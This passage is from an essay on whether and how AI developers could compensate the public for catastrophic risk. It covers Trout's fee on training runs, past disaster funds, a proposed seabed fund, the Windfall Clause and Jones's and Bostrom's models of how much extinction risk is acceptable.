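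*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests that the money should most naturally go to the public health and disaster agencies that would bear the cost of a pandemic. It leaves open whether the money should stay in one country or be shared internationally, which determines whether the charge compensates people abroad.

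The US government chose a different approach. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced case-by-case review of the most dangerous experiments.

### A fee for training an AI model

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a similar charge for AI. A developer would pay the government for each training run above a certain amount of effective compute, the number of calculations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts surveyed regularly, perhaps once a year, would estimate how likely they were. Developers would have to take part in the survey because they know most about their own systems.

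Developers would have a reason to say their models were safe. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The method gives the highest scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a training run has more than a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster. The experts predict on average that 20% of them will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(30/20), or about 0.41. Those who said no score ln(70/80), or about −0.13. (The full method also rewards accurate predictions.)

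Experts do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will tend to expect more yes answers than her colleagues expect. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer yes, which makes yes her best answer.

This works only if a respondent expects most of the others to be honest and has no stronger reason to lie. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and he would fine anyone who colluded. He would also either make the rewards for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. With the second option, a developer could still gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models.

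A more basic weakness is that sincere experts can be wrong. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but nobody can check an estimated 0.02% chance of catastrophe that way. If most experts share a mistaken estimate, the method will pay them for reporting it honestly. Trout says that the available studies fit the theory but that the method needs more testing.

It also isn't clear how closely the fee would follow a developer's behaviour. Trout's sample question for the experts is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. If the fee depended only on compute, a careful developer and a reckless one who used the same amount would pay the same, which is his criticism of the nuclear fees. He mentions individualised fees, but to set those the experts would have to judge each developer's precautions.

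Trout would spend the revenue on safety research that helps developers reduce their fees. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would top up each project under a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Each *c* is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1m each, the government adds $12m and the project receives $16m. If one developer gives $4m alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that helps many developers, since any one of them would be tempted to let the others pay for it.

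The scheme could make everyone safer, which people at risk might value more than a payment of a few dollars each. But none of the money would compensate them for the remaining danger, and money spent on research would not be available to victims. The fee formally buys an indemnity from the government, so after a disaster the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

### Can anyone measure the risk well enough to charge for it?

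Weil thinks a tax suits climate change better than AI. Economists can estimate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide fairly transparently, but hardly anyone could trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, nobody knows how much danger a given training run adds, but investigators could probably trace much of the harm caused by an AI system back to its developer.

In the running example, the fair charge depends heavily on the estimated probability of the $100tn accident. If the accident is ten times less likely than assumed, the charge falls from $25.1bn a year to $7.1bn. If it is ten times more likely, the charge rises to $205.1bn, about three times Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate.

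The charge also depends on how an agency combines the experts' answers. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a $100tn accident at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 1%. A charge based on the median answer would be $10bn a year, while one based on the average would be $109bn, of which $100bn comes from the tenth expert's answer.

Weil's alternative, punitive damages for near misses, needs a similar estimate. Trout expects juries' estimates to vary widely, and he thinks developers might see lawyers as a less risky investment than safety. A fee would give developers a clearer signal, because they could learn in advance from the survey questions which risks they had to reduce.

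Weil's objection is a strong one against claims to know the right charge, but a weaker one against charging at all. Even if a government could only narrow the right charge to between $7bn and $205bn a year, it would still know that zero was too low. The lowest charge in that range would still include the full $5bn for the $5tn accident, so the company would still take the $2bn precaution. The larger danger is a charge that is far too high, which could stop work that would have done more good than harm. And being able to trace harm easily to a developer helps little after a catastrophe if no court can make the developer pay.

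### What happened to real funds

To pay victims, someone has to save the money or promise it in advance. Governments and international bodies have tried several arrangements.

| Fund | Who pays | When | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| International oil pollution funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | Mostly after a spill | Up to about $1bn per spill |
| US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Oil companies, through a tax on each barrel | Before a spill | $1bn per spill under the 1990 law |
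| California Wildfire Fund | Electricity companies' shareholders and customers | Mostly before a fire | About $21bn in total |
| World Bank pandemic bond and related swaps | Investors, with donors paying them interest | Before an outbreak | $425m |
| COVAX no-fault scheme | Donors, at 10 cents a dose at first | Before an injury | A set formula for each victim |

Governments created the first international fund to compensate victims of oil spills after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit, and the fund pays claims above it. The fund keeps only a modest reserve, so when it expects large claims, it bills companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year, in proportion to how much they receive. That works because the world's oil companies are still in business after a spill. The few leading AI developers might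 not be able to pay such a bill after an AI catastrophe.

When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172m was available from the shipowner's insurer and the fund. At first the fund could promise victims only 15% of their proven losses, because it had to keep enough to pay something to everyone. Spanish courts later put the damage at roughly €1.6bn. Governments have since added another layer of cover, which raises the total to about $1bn per spill for countries that join.

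The American oil fund collects its money in advance, but it is small compared with the worst spills. The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010 cost BP more than $60bn. Victims did fairly well mainly because BP was rich enough to pay.

California set up its wildfire fund in 2019, after claims from earlier fires had driven the electricity company PG&E into bankruptcy. Shareholders and customers were each to provide half of the fund's $21bn over several years, and the fund would pay claims above the first $1bn. In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Southern California Edison, the local electricity company, has said its equipment may have been involved. By that summer the fund's administrator was warning that this fire alone could exhaust it. In September 2025 lawmakers approved another $18bn, again split between shareholders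 and customers.

The wildfire fund also shows how protecting victims can weaken deterrence. A company has to repay what the fund spends on its behalf only if it acted imprudently, and then only up to a cap, which for Edison was a little under $4bn.

The pandemic bond of 2017 avoided the long wait for a fund to fill up because investors handed over the money at the start. They would lose some or all of it if an outbreak met certain conditions. In return they received high interest, which on the riskier part of the bond was more than 11 percentage points above a benchmark rate. But an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bond, because the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country.

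Covid-19 triggered the bond in mid-April 2020, months after the first reported cases. The bond and related contracts paid $196m to 64 poor countries, an average of about $3m each. The World Bank didn't renew the scheme. Investors could in principle put up money for AI disasters in the same way, but the whole catastrophe-bond market was worth only around $60bn in late 2025, little more than 1% of a $5tn loss.

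COVAX, the programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault scheme for people in 92 countries and territories. People seriously injured by a vaccine could receive a lump sum without proving that anyone had been careless. The sum depended on how severe the injury was and on the country's income per person, so people in poorer countries received less for the same injury. Anyone who accepted it gave up the right to sue. According to Tran, such schemes made compensation quick and predictable, even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts, and freed manufacturers from the threat of lawsuits around the world.

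Donors paid for the COVAX scheme, so it gave manufacturers no financial reason to make vaccines safer. That may have been acceptable for vaccines, which governments wanted companies to supply quickly, but it would be harder to defend for AI. The administrators of a no-fault scheme for AI would still have to decide which injuries AI had caused.

### The seabed fund that doesn't exist yet

Governments are trying to agree on a fund for deep-sea mining before commercial mining begins. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains who would have to pay for damage.

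The company owes the full amount of any damage from its wrongful acts. The sponsoring state owes compensation only if it failed in its own duties and that failure helped cause the damage. So if the company can't pay in full, nobody has to cover the rest unless the sponsor's own failure contributed to the damage.

Some governments argued that the sponsor should pay whatever the company couldn't. The chamber found no basis for this in the convention or in customary international law. It suggested that the International Seabed Authority, the body that regulates this mining, consider setting up a trust fund.

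Fifteen years later, the fund exists only in draft. Under the draft in the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Friends of the President Group* (2026), mining companies would pay once before starting and then every year. The fund would compensate victims only after they had exhausted every other way of claiming from the company. The draft does not yet set the fund's minimum size, the standard of proof or who can claim. Some governments don't want to rely mainly on the polluters' money, and the report says the draft "does not represent consensus".

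Wang, Wang and Pan, in *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area*, see significant progress in the drafting since 2019. But according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026), many members of the Authority's Council still called liability a key outstanding issue in July 2026, and Canada and Spain offered to lead a working group on it. The Authority's annual meeting then ended without agreed mining rules, as Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reported. More than 45 states want a moratorium instead.

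The United States, which never joined the convention, has begun to license seabed mining under its own law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the country still has customary duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects beforehand. Those duties don't raise money for a fund, however, and a company that mined only under an American licence would presumably not contribute to the Authority's fund, even though the sediment it stirred up could drift well beyond its licensed area. A fund for AI would face the same difficulty if the United States, home to several of the leading developers, stayed outside it.

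### Four thousand years of saving

Suppose every government did join an AI fund, and the company in the running example paid its fair charge of $25.1bn every year. If the fund spent nothing and earned no interest, it would need about 4,000 years to save $100tn.

The fund would collect enough on average, but the accident could happen in its first year, before the fund had collected enough to pay for the damage. An insurer saving up for the $5tn accident would have the same problem.

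Investing the money would make the fund grow much faster, but still too slowly to cover a catastrophe in the next few decades, which is when most people who fear one from AI think it could happen. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, the fund would hold about $830bn after 20 years, less than 1% of the $100tn loss. It would take about 110 years to reach the full amount, or about 220 years with a return of 2%.

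A fund that large would also have to own shares, bonds and buildings, which are valuable only while the economy works. A $100tn accident could destroy much of their value just when victims needed the money. Stores of grain, medicine and spare parts for power grids would keep their value better, though they would help people survive the disaster more than compensate them for it. The fund could borrow against future charges, but only if lenders still had money and the AI industry survived to pay those charges.

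### What a fund could still do

After ten years without interest or claims, the fund would hold $251bn. That could cover the losses from a $200bn accident if the company's shares collapsed before victims collected anything. It would cover about 5% of the losses from the $5tn accident.

A fund can also pay more quickly than liability claims do. Canada waited three years for payment over Cosmos 954, and the last claimants against Iraq waited three decades. A fund that paid fixed sums without proof of fault could send $1,000 each to 250 million people while courts were still deciding who was responsible. That wouldn't compensate someone who had lost a house, but it could pay for food and shelter. The fund would need simple payment conditions set in advance, and the Ebola outbreak shows how badly such conditions can fail.

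The best reason to have a fund may be that it can hold money outside the state of origin. Ukraine hopes to collect from Russian reserves that happened to be in Belgium when the full-scale invasion began. A fund for AI could deliberately spread its money among several foreign countries so that no single government could freeze it all. An independent body would decide when to pay, and the developer's home state would have no veto. If half of the $5tn loss fell on foreigners, $251bn held for them would cover about a tenth of their losses, whether or not the home state was willing to pay.

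The developer's government might forbid such payments. Other countries could respond by making contributions a condition of selling AI products to their citizens. A developer that wanted customers in Europe, India and Japan would then have to pay in, even if its own government never signed a treaty. But this condition would not affect a developer that used its most dangerous system only internally and sold nothing abroad.

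## Does a share of the benefits compensate for the risk?

If advanced AI goes well, its developers could become far richer. They could promise a share of those gains to everyone they endanger now, instead of trying to save enough beforehand to cover a catastrophe.

### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that fairness requires giving a share of the benefits to those who bear the risk. They assume that someone may build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) this century, and that it would bring some risk of extinction. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk, so they write that she should also receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well.

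They generalise this to other dangers as a Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when full payment after the harm would be impossible, for example because the victim has died or the perpetrator lacks enough money or insurance.

Charging developers for expected harm can stop worthwhile research, according to a footnote. Suppose a laboratory's research would bring the public $10bn of benefits and $1bn of expected harm, but earn the laboratory only $500m. Charging the laboratory $1bn for the harm would stop the research, even though its benefits are ten times the expected harm. Sharing profits mostly avoids this problem, because a developer pays only if it makes a profit.

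The argument doesn't establish how much the girl should get. Bostrom and colleagues want everyone alive during the transition, and anyone else it could harm, to receive "some share of the benefit". Even a dollar each would meet that standard, though it would hardly be in proportion to the risk.

### The Windfall Clause

The most developed plan for sharing the gains is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The name comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*.

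O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose rates that work like income tax bands, based on the company's profits as a share of world output. The middle column below converts the bands into dollars, using projected world output of $123.6tn for 2026.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit in 2026 | Share of profit in this band that the company gives away |
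|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $124bn | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $124bn to $1.24tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.24tn to $12.4tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.4tn | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5tn in 2060, when world output is $268tn (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268bn, 1% on the next $2.412tn ($24bn) and 20% on the remaining $2.32tn ($464bn). The total is $488bn, just under a tenth of its profit.

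Anthropic would owe nothing yet. At its third-quarter rate, it sells about $68bn a year, and even if all of that were profit, it would fall well inside the first band.

The promise is therefore cheap to make early. For a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that $5tn a year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of signing at about $650m, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think American law would allow it, because courts judge a company's gifts by their expected cost at the time of the commitment. A developer that now saw a 10% chance of such profits would face about ten times the expected cost and might be less willing to sign.

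Compensation for danger plays little part in the proposal. Its four main motives are to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the expectation that companies develop AI for the common good. Risk comes up only in the conclusion, which mentions that humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way".

### Who would the new funds pay?

Several politicians and companies proposed public funds in 2026. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, suggests ways to share prosperity. One is a national wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest in businesses and distribute the returns to American citizens (The Next Web, 2026). It would resemble Alaska's Permanent Fund, which shares the state's oil wealth with residents.

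OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios at the time that the two most immediate dangers were cyberattacks and biological weapons made with the help of AI. But the fund isn't meant to compensate for them. According to DevStyler, OpenAI's concern is that a few companies, possibly including itself, could end up with most of the gains.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of leading AI companies through a one-time tax. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* puts the expected value of the fund holding this stock at about $7tn. A 5% annual dividend would pay each American more than $1,000 a year.

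Sanders justifies his fund by arguing that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge. He wrote that the wealth "must benefit humanity", as quoted in Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?*, yet the fund would pay only Americans. If the same total were divided among 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43.

Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, called for a National AI Dividend Fund, another national scheme, in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Of these plans, only the Windfall Clause would be likely to pay the girl in Azerbaijan, and the danger to her is not a main reason for paying under any of them.

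Sanders's bill could still help her, because the fund's managers could use its votes to block company decisions they thought were bad for the United States, which might include decisions dangerous for everyone. But a public that lives partly on AI dividends may become reluctant to restrain AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

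### How large would the share have to be?

A developer makes this kind of promise before anyone knows how AI will turn out, but pays only if it turns out well. That isn't a serious defect for the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to use the money if extinction happened.

The survivors' payment does have to be slightly larger, because people might not live to collect it. Let *p* be the probability of death and *V* the value of a statistical life. A simple advance payment would be *pV*. If survivors alone receive a payment *s*, its expected value has to match that sum:

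(1 − *p*) × *s* = *pV*

so

*s* = *pV* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With a 1% risk of death and a life valued at $1m, each survivor must receive $10,101, instead of $10,000 in advance.

| Risk of extinction | Payment to each survivor | Total for 8.2 billion survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100.01 | $820bn |
| 1% | $10,101 | $83tn |
| 10% | $111,111 | $911tn |
| 50% | $1m | $8,200tn |

The great advantage of sharing AI's benefits is that the money might exist by the time it is due. Compensating for a 1% risk today would take about two-thirds of a year's world output. If AI had made the world economy ten times larger, the same payment would be less than 7% of a year's output.

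Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of it would be enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. It would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes only about six doublings. By the formula, one year of that income would compensate for a 3.8% risk.

The Windfall Clause would pay much less. In its $5tn example, the company's $488bn comes to about $60 per person, which would compensate for a risk of about 1 in 17,000. The same payment every year forever, discounted at 5% a year, would be worth about $1,200 per person and would compensate for a risk of about 1 in 840. If the payments begin only in 2060, many people who bore the risk will have died of old age.

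For larger risks the formula asks too little, because it treats every extra dollar as equally valuable. As with advance payments, there is also a level of danger beyond which no sum is enough:

largest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare now ÷ best attainable welfare)

Someone who already has 80% of the best welfare that AI could bring could reasonably accept a risk of at most 20% to reach that best level, and someone at 95% could accept at most 5%. A person in desperate poverty might be at 30%, and could reasonably accept a far higher risk to reach the same level.

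### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much extinction risk a population should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it, and should continue as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) < *g*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *c* is consumption per person, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, who consume around $40,000 a year and value a year of life at around $250,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to another dollar. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

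If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, how long people would choose to run the AI depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they already are. They would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had faced a total risk of 4%. If *γ* is 3, the total risk falls to 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, for any of these three values of *γ*.

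Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". In a second model, he avoids guessing the risk and instead asks how large a one-off chance of extinction would be worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
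| 10% growth and lives of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little when *γ* is 2 or more, because welfare then has a ceiling. With *γ* at 2, Americans today already have six-sevenths of the most welfare that consumption could give them. The limit on acceptable risk would therefore be about 14%, but Jones gets half that because people would have grown richer without AI.

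Jones's limits on acceptable risk assume that everyone enjoys the growth equally. For *γ* = 2, his formula gives a limit of 4.9% for people whose consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The limit falls to 1.5% for someone whose consumption grows by 3%, and to zero for someone who gets neither extra growth nor a longer life. So Jones's results don't justify endangering the girl in Azerbaijan unless the gains reach her.

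The people who decide may also be less risk averse than the people at risk. In slides restating the result, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". A developer who values money as if *γ* were 1 could sincerely believe that a gamble is good for humanity when most people would refuse it.

### If the benefit is a longer life

Longer lives raise Jones's limits so much because they are, as he puts it, "in the same units" as the risk. A person with plenty of money may have little use for more, but could still want another century of life. Better medicine could offset a one-off 1% risk of death because survivors would benefit from the lower death rate for the rest of their lives. It couldn't offset a 1% risk that recurred every year.

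In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this argument furthest. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33%.

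However, a gamble isn't acceptable just because it raises the average outcome. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* itself observes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. Bostrom's more detailed models discount distant years, and under them it is often best to wait while safety improves. The models also leave out people who haven't been born. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's case for moving quickly "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

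Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He accepts that many people would disagree and might tolerate less risk.

### Profit is a poor measure of danger

The Windfall Clause bases companies' payments on how much they earn, which may have little to do with how much danger they created. A company that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone and then earns $100bn a year owes nothing, while a harmless company that earns $5tn owes $488bn.

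The amount also depends on how the profits are divided among companies. If five companies each earned $1tn in the 2060 example, they would owe about $37bn between them, less than a tenth of what one company would owe on $5tn. If competition eliminated their large profits, they would owe nothing, although customers would gain from lower prices.

Companies with equal profits pay the same, however much risk they took. Suppose one took a 0.1% risk of extinction and another took a 1% risk. By the survivors' formula, they should pay about $1,001 and $10,101 per person respectively, but each would owe $488bn in total. The company that took the 1% risk even has a slightly lower expected payment, because it is less likely that anyone will survive to be paid.

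One reply is that sharing could make the whole industry more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing to build powerful AI, which can cut corners on safety to go faster. It finds that if they sign early enough, a clause can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every company better off on average. The companies gain most when the race is most dangerous. A plausible reason is that a company has less to gain from winning if the winner must share the prize. This advantage depends on enough of the companies signing, and the clause itself doesn't reduce what a company owes if it works more safely. That would require a separate charge on risk.

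### When the payment never arrives

There would be plenty to share if AI succeeded and nobody to pay after extinction, but a promise of profits is worth very little after a catastrophe that most people survive. If the $100tn accident in the running example ruined the AI industry, there would be no windfall, and survivors would get nothing when they needed it most.

A developer could in principle make up for this by paying more if things go well. Suppose someone with $60,000 has a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in an AI disaster. An extra $505 in the good outcome would balance the expected loss in dollars. But money matters more to someone who has only $10,000 left, so the payment would have to be about $1,100 if *γ* is 1 and about $3,200 if *γ* is 2. Sending help after the disaster would be better, but that requires a prepaid fund or another source of money that the accident wouldn't destroy.

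Even after a success, the company might not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could hide its profits through accounting or break its promise. They think careful drafting and monitoring would help, but concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a company from breaking its promise. A company that earned a tenth of the world's income might be able to defy most courts, much as the United States defied the judgment for Nicaragua.

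If people think there is only a 50% chance that the company will honour its promise, the promised payment has to double, from $10,101 to $20,202 for a 1% risk. If they think there is only a 10% chance that it will, the payment for the same risk has to be about $101,000.

Handing over shares now, as Sanders proposes, would be harder to undo than a promise to pay decades later, because the public would already own part of the company. But a later government could still sell the shares or spend the dividends on something else, and people in other countries would have no claim to either without a treaty.

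### Money that people may be owed anyway

Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons why people might deserve a share of AI's gains even if AI carried no danger. Nobody yet knows who will profit from superintelligence, so most people would benefit from agreeing in advance to share the gains, as they would from insurance. And if AI makes some countries or companies extremely rich, they could transform everyone else's lives by giving away a tiny fraction of their wealth.

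*Democratising AI* (2023) adds that sharing profits could help people who lose their jobs, keep poorer countries from falling further behind and recognise the human work in the training data, which it describes as the product of "centuries of human effort". If these are good reasons to share profits, a developer can't also count the money it owes for them as compensation for risk. An employer who injures a worker doesn't compensate her by paying the wages she had already earned. If the girl in Azerbaijan were owed $5,000 for other reasons, compensation for a 1% risk would bring the total to $15,101.

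A defender of sharing the benefits could argue that only the result matters. If AI leaves a person exposed to its risks healthier, richer and likely to live longer, she may well be better off overall, whether or not the money she receives counts as compensation. That seems like the right way to judge whether the project was good for her. But vaccines and cheaper goods would then count as well as cash, so a developer could claim to have compensated her without paying her anything. Being better off also wouldn't mean that she had agreed to the risk.
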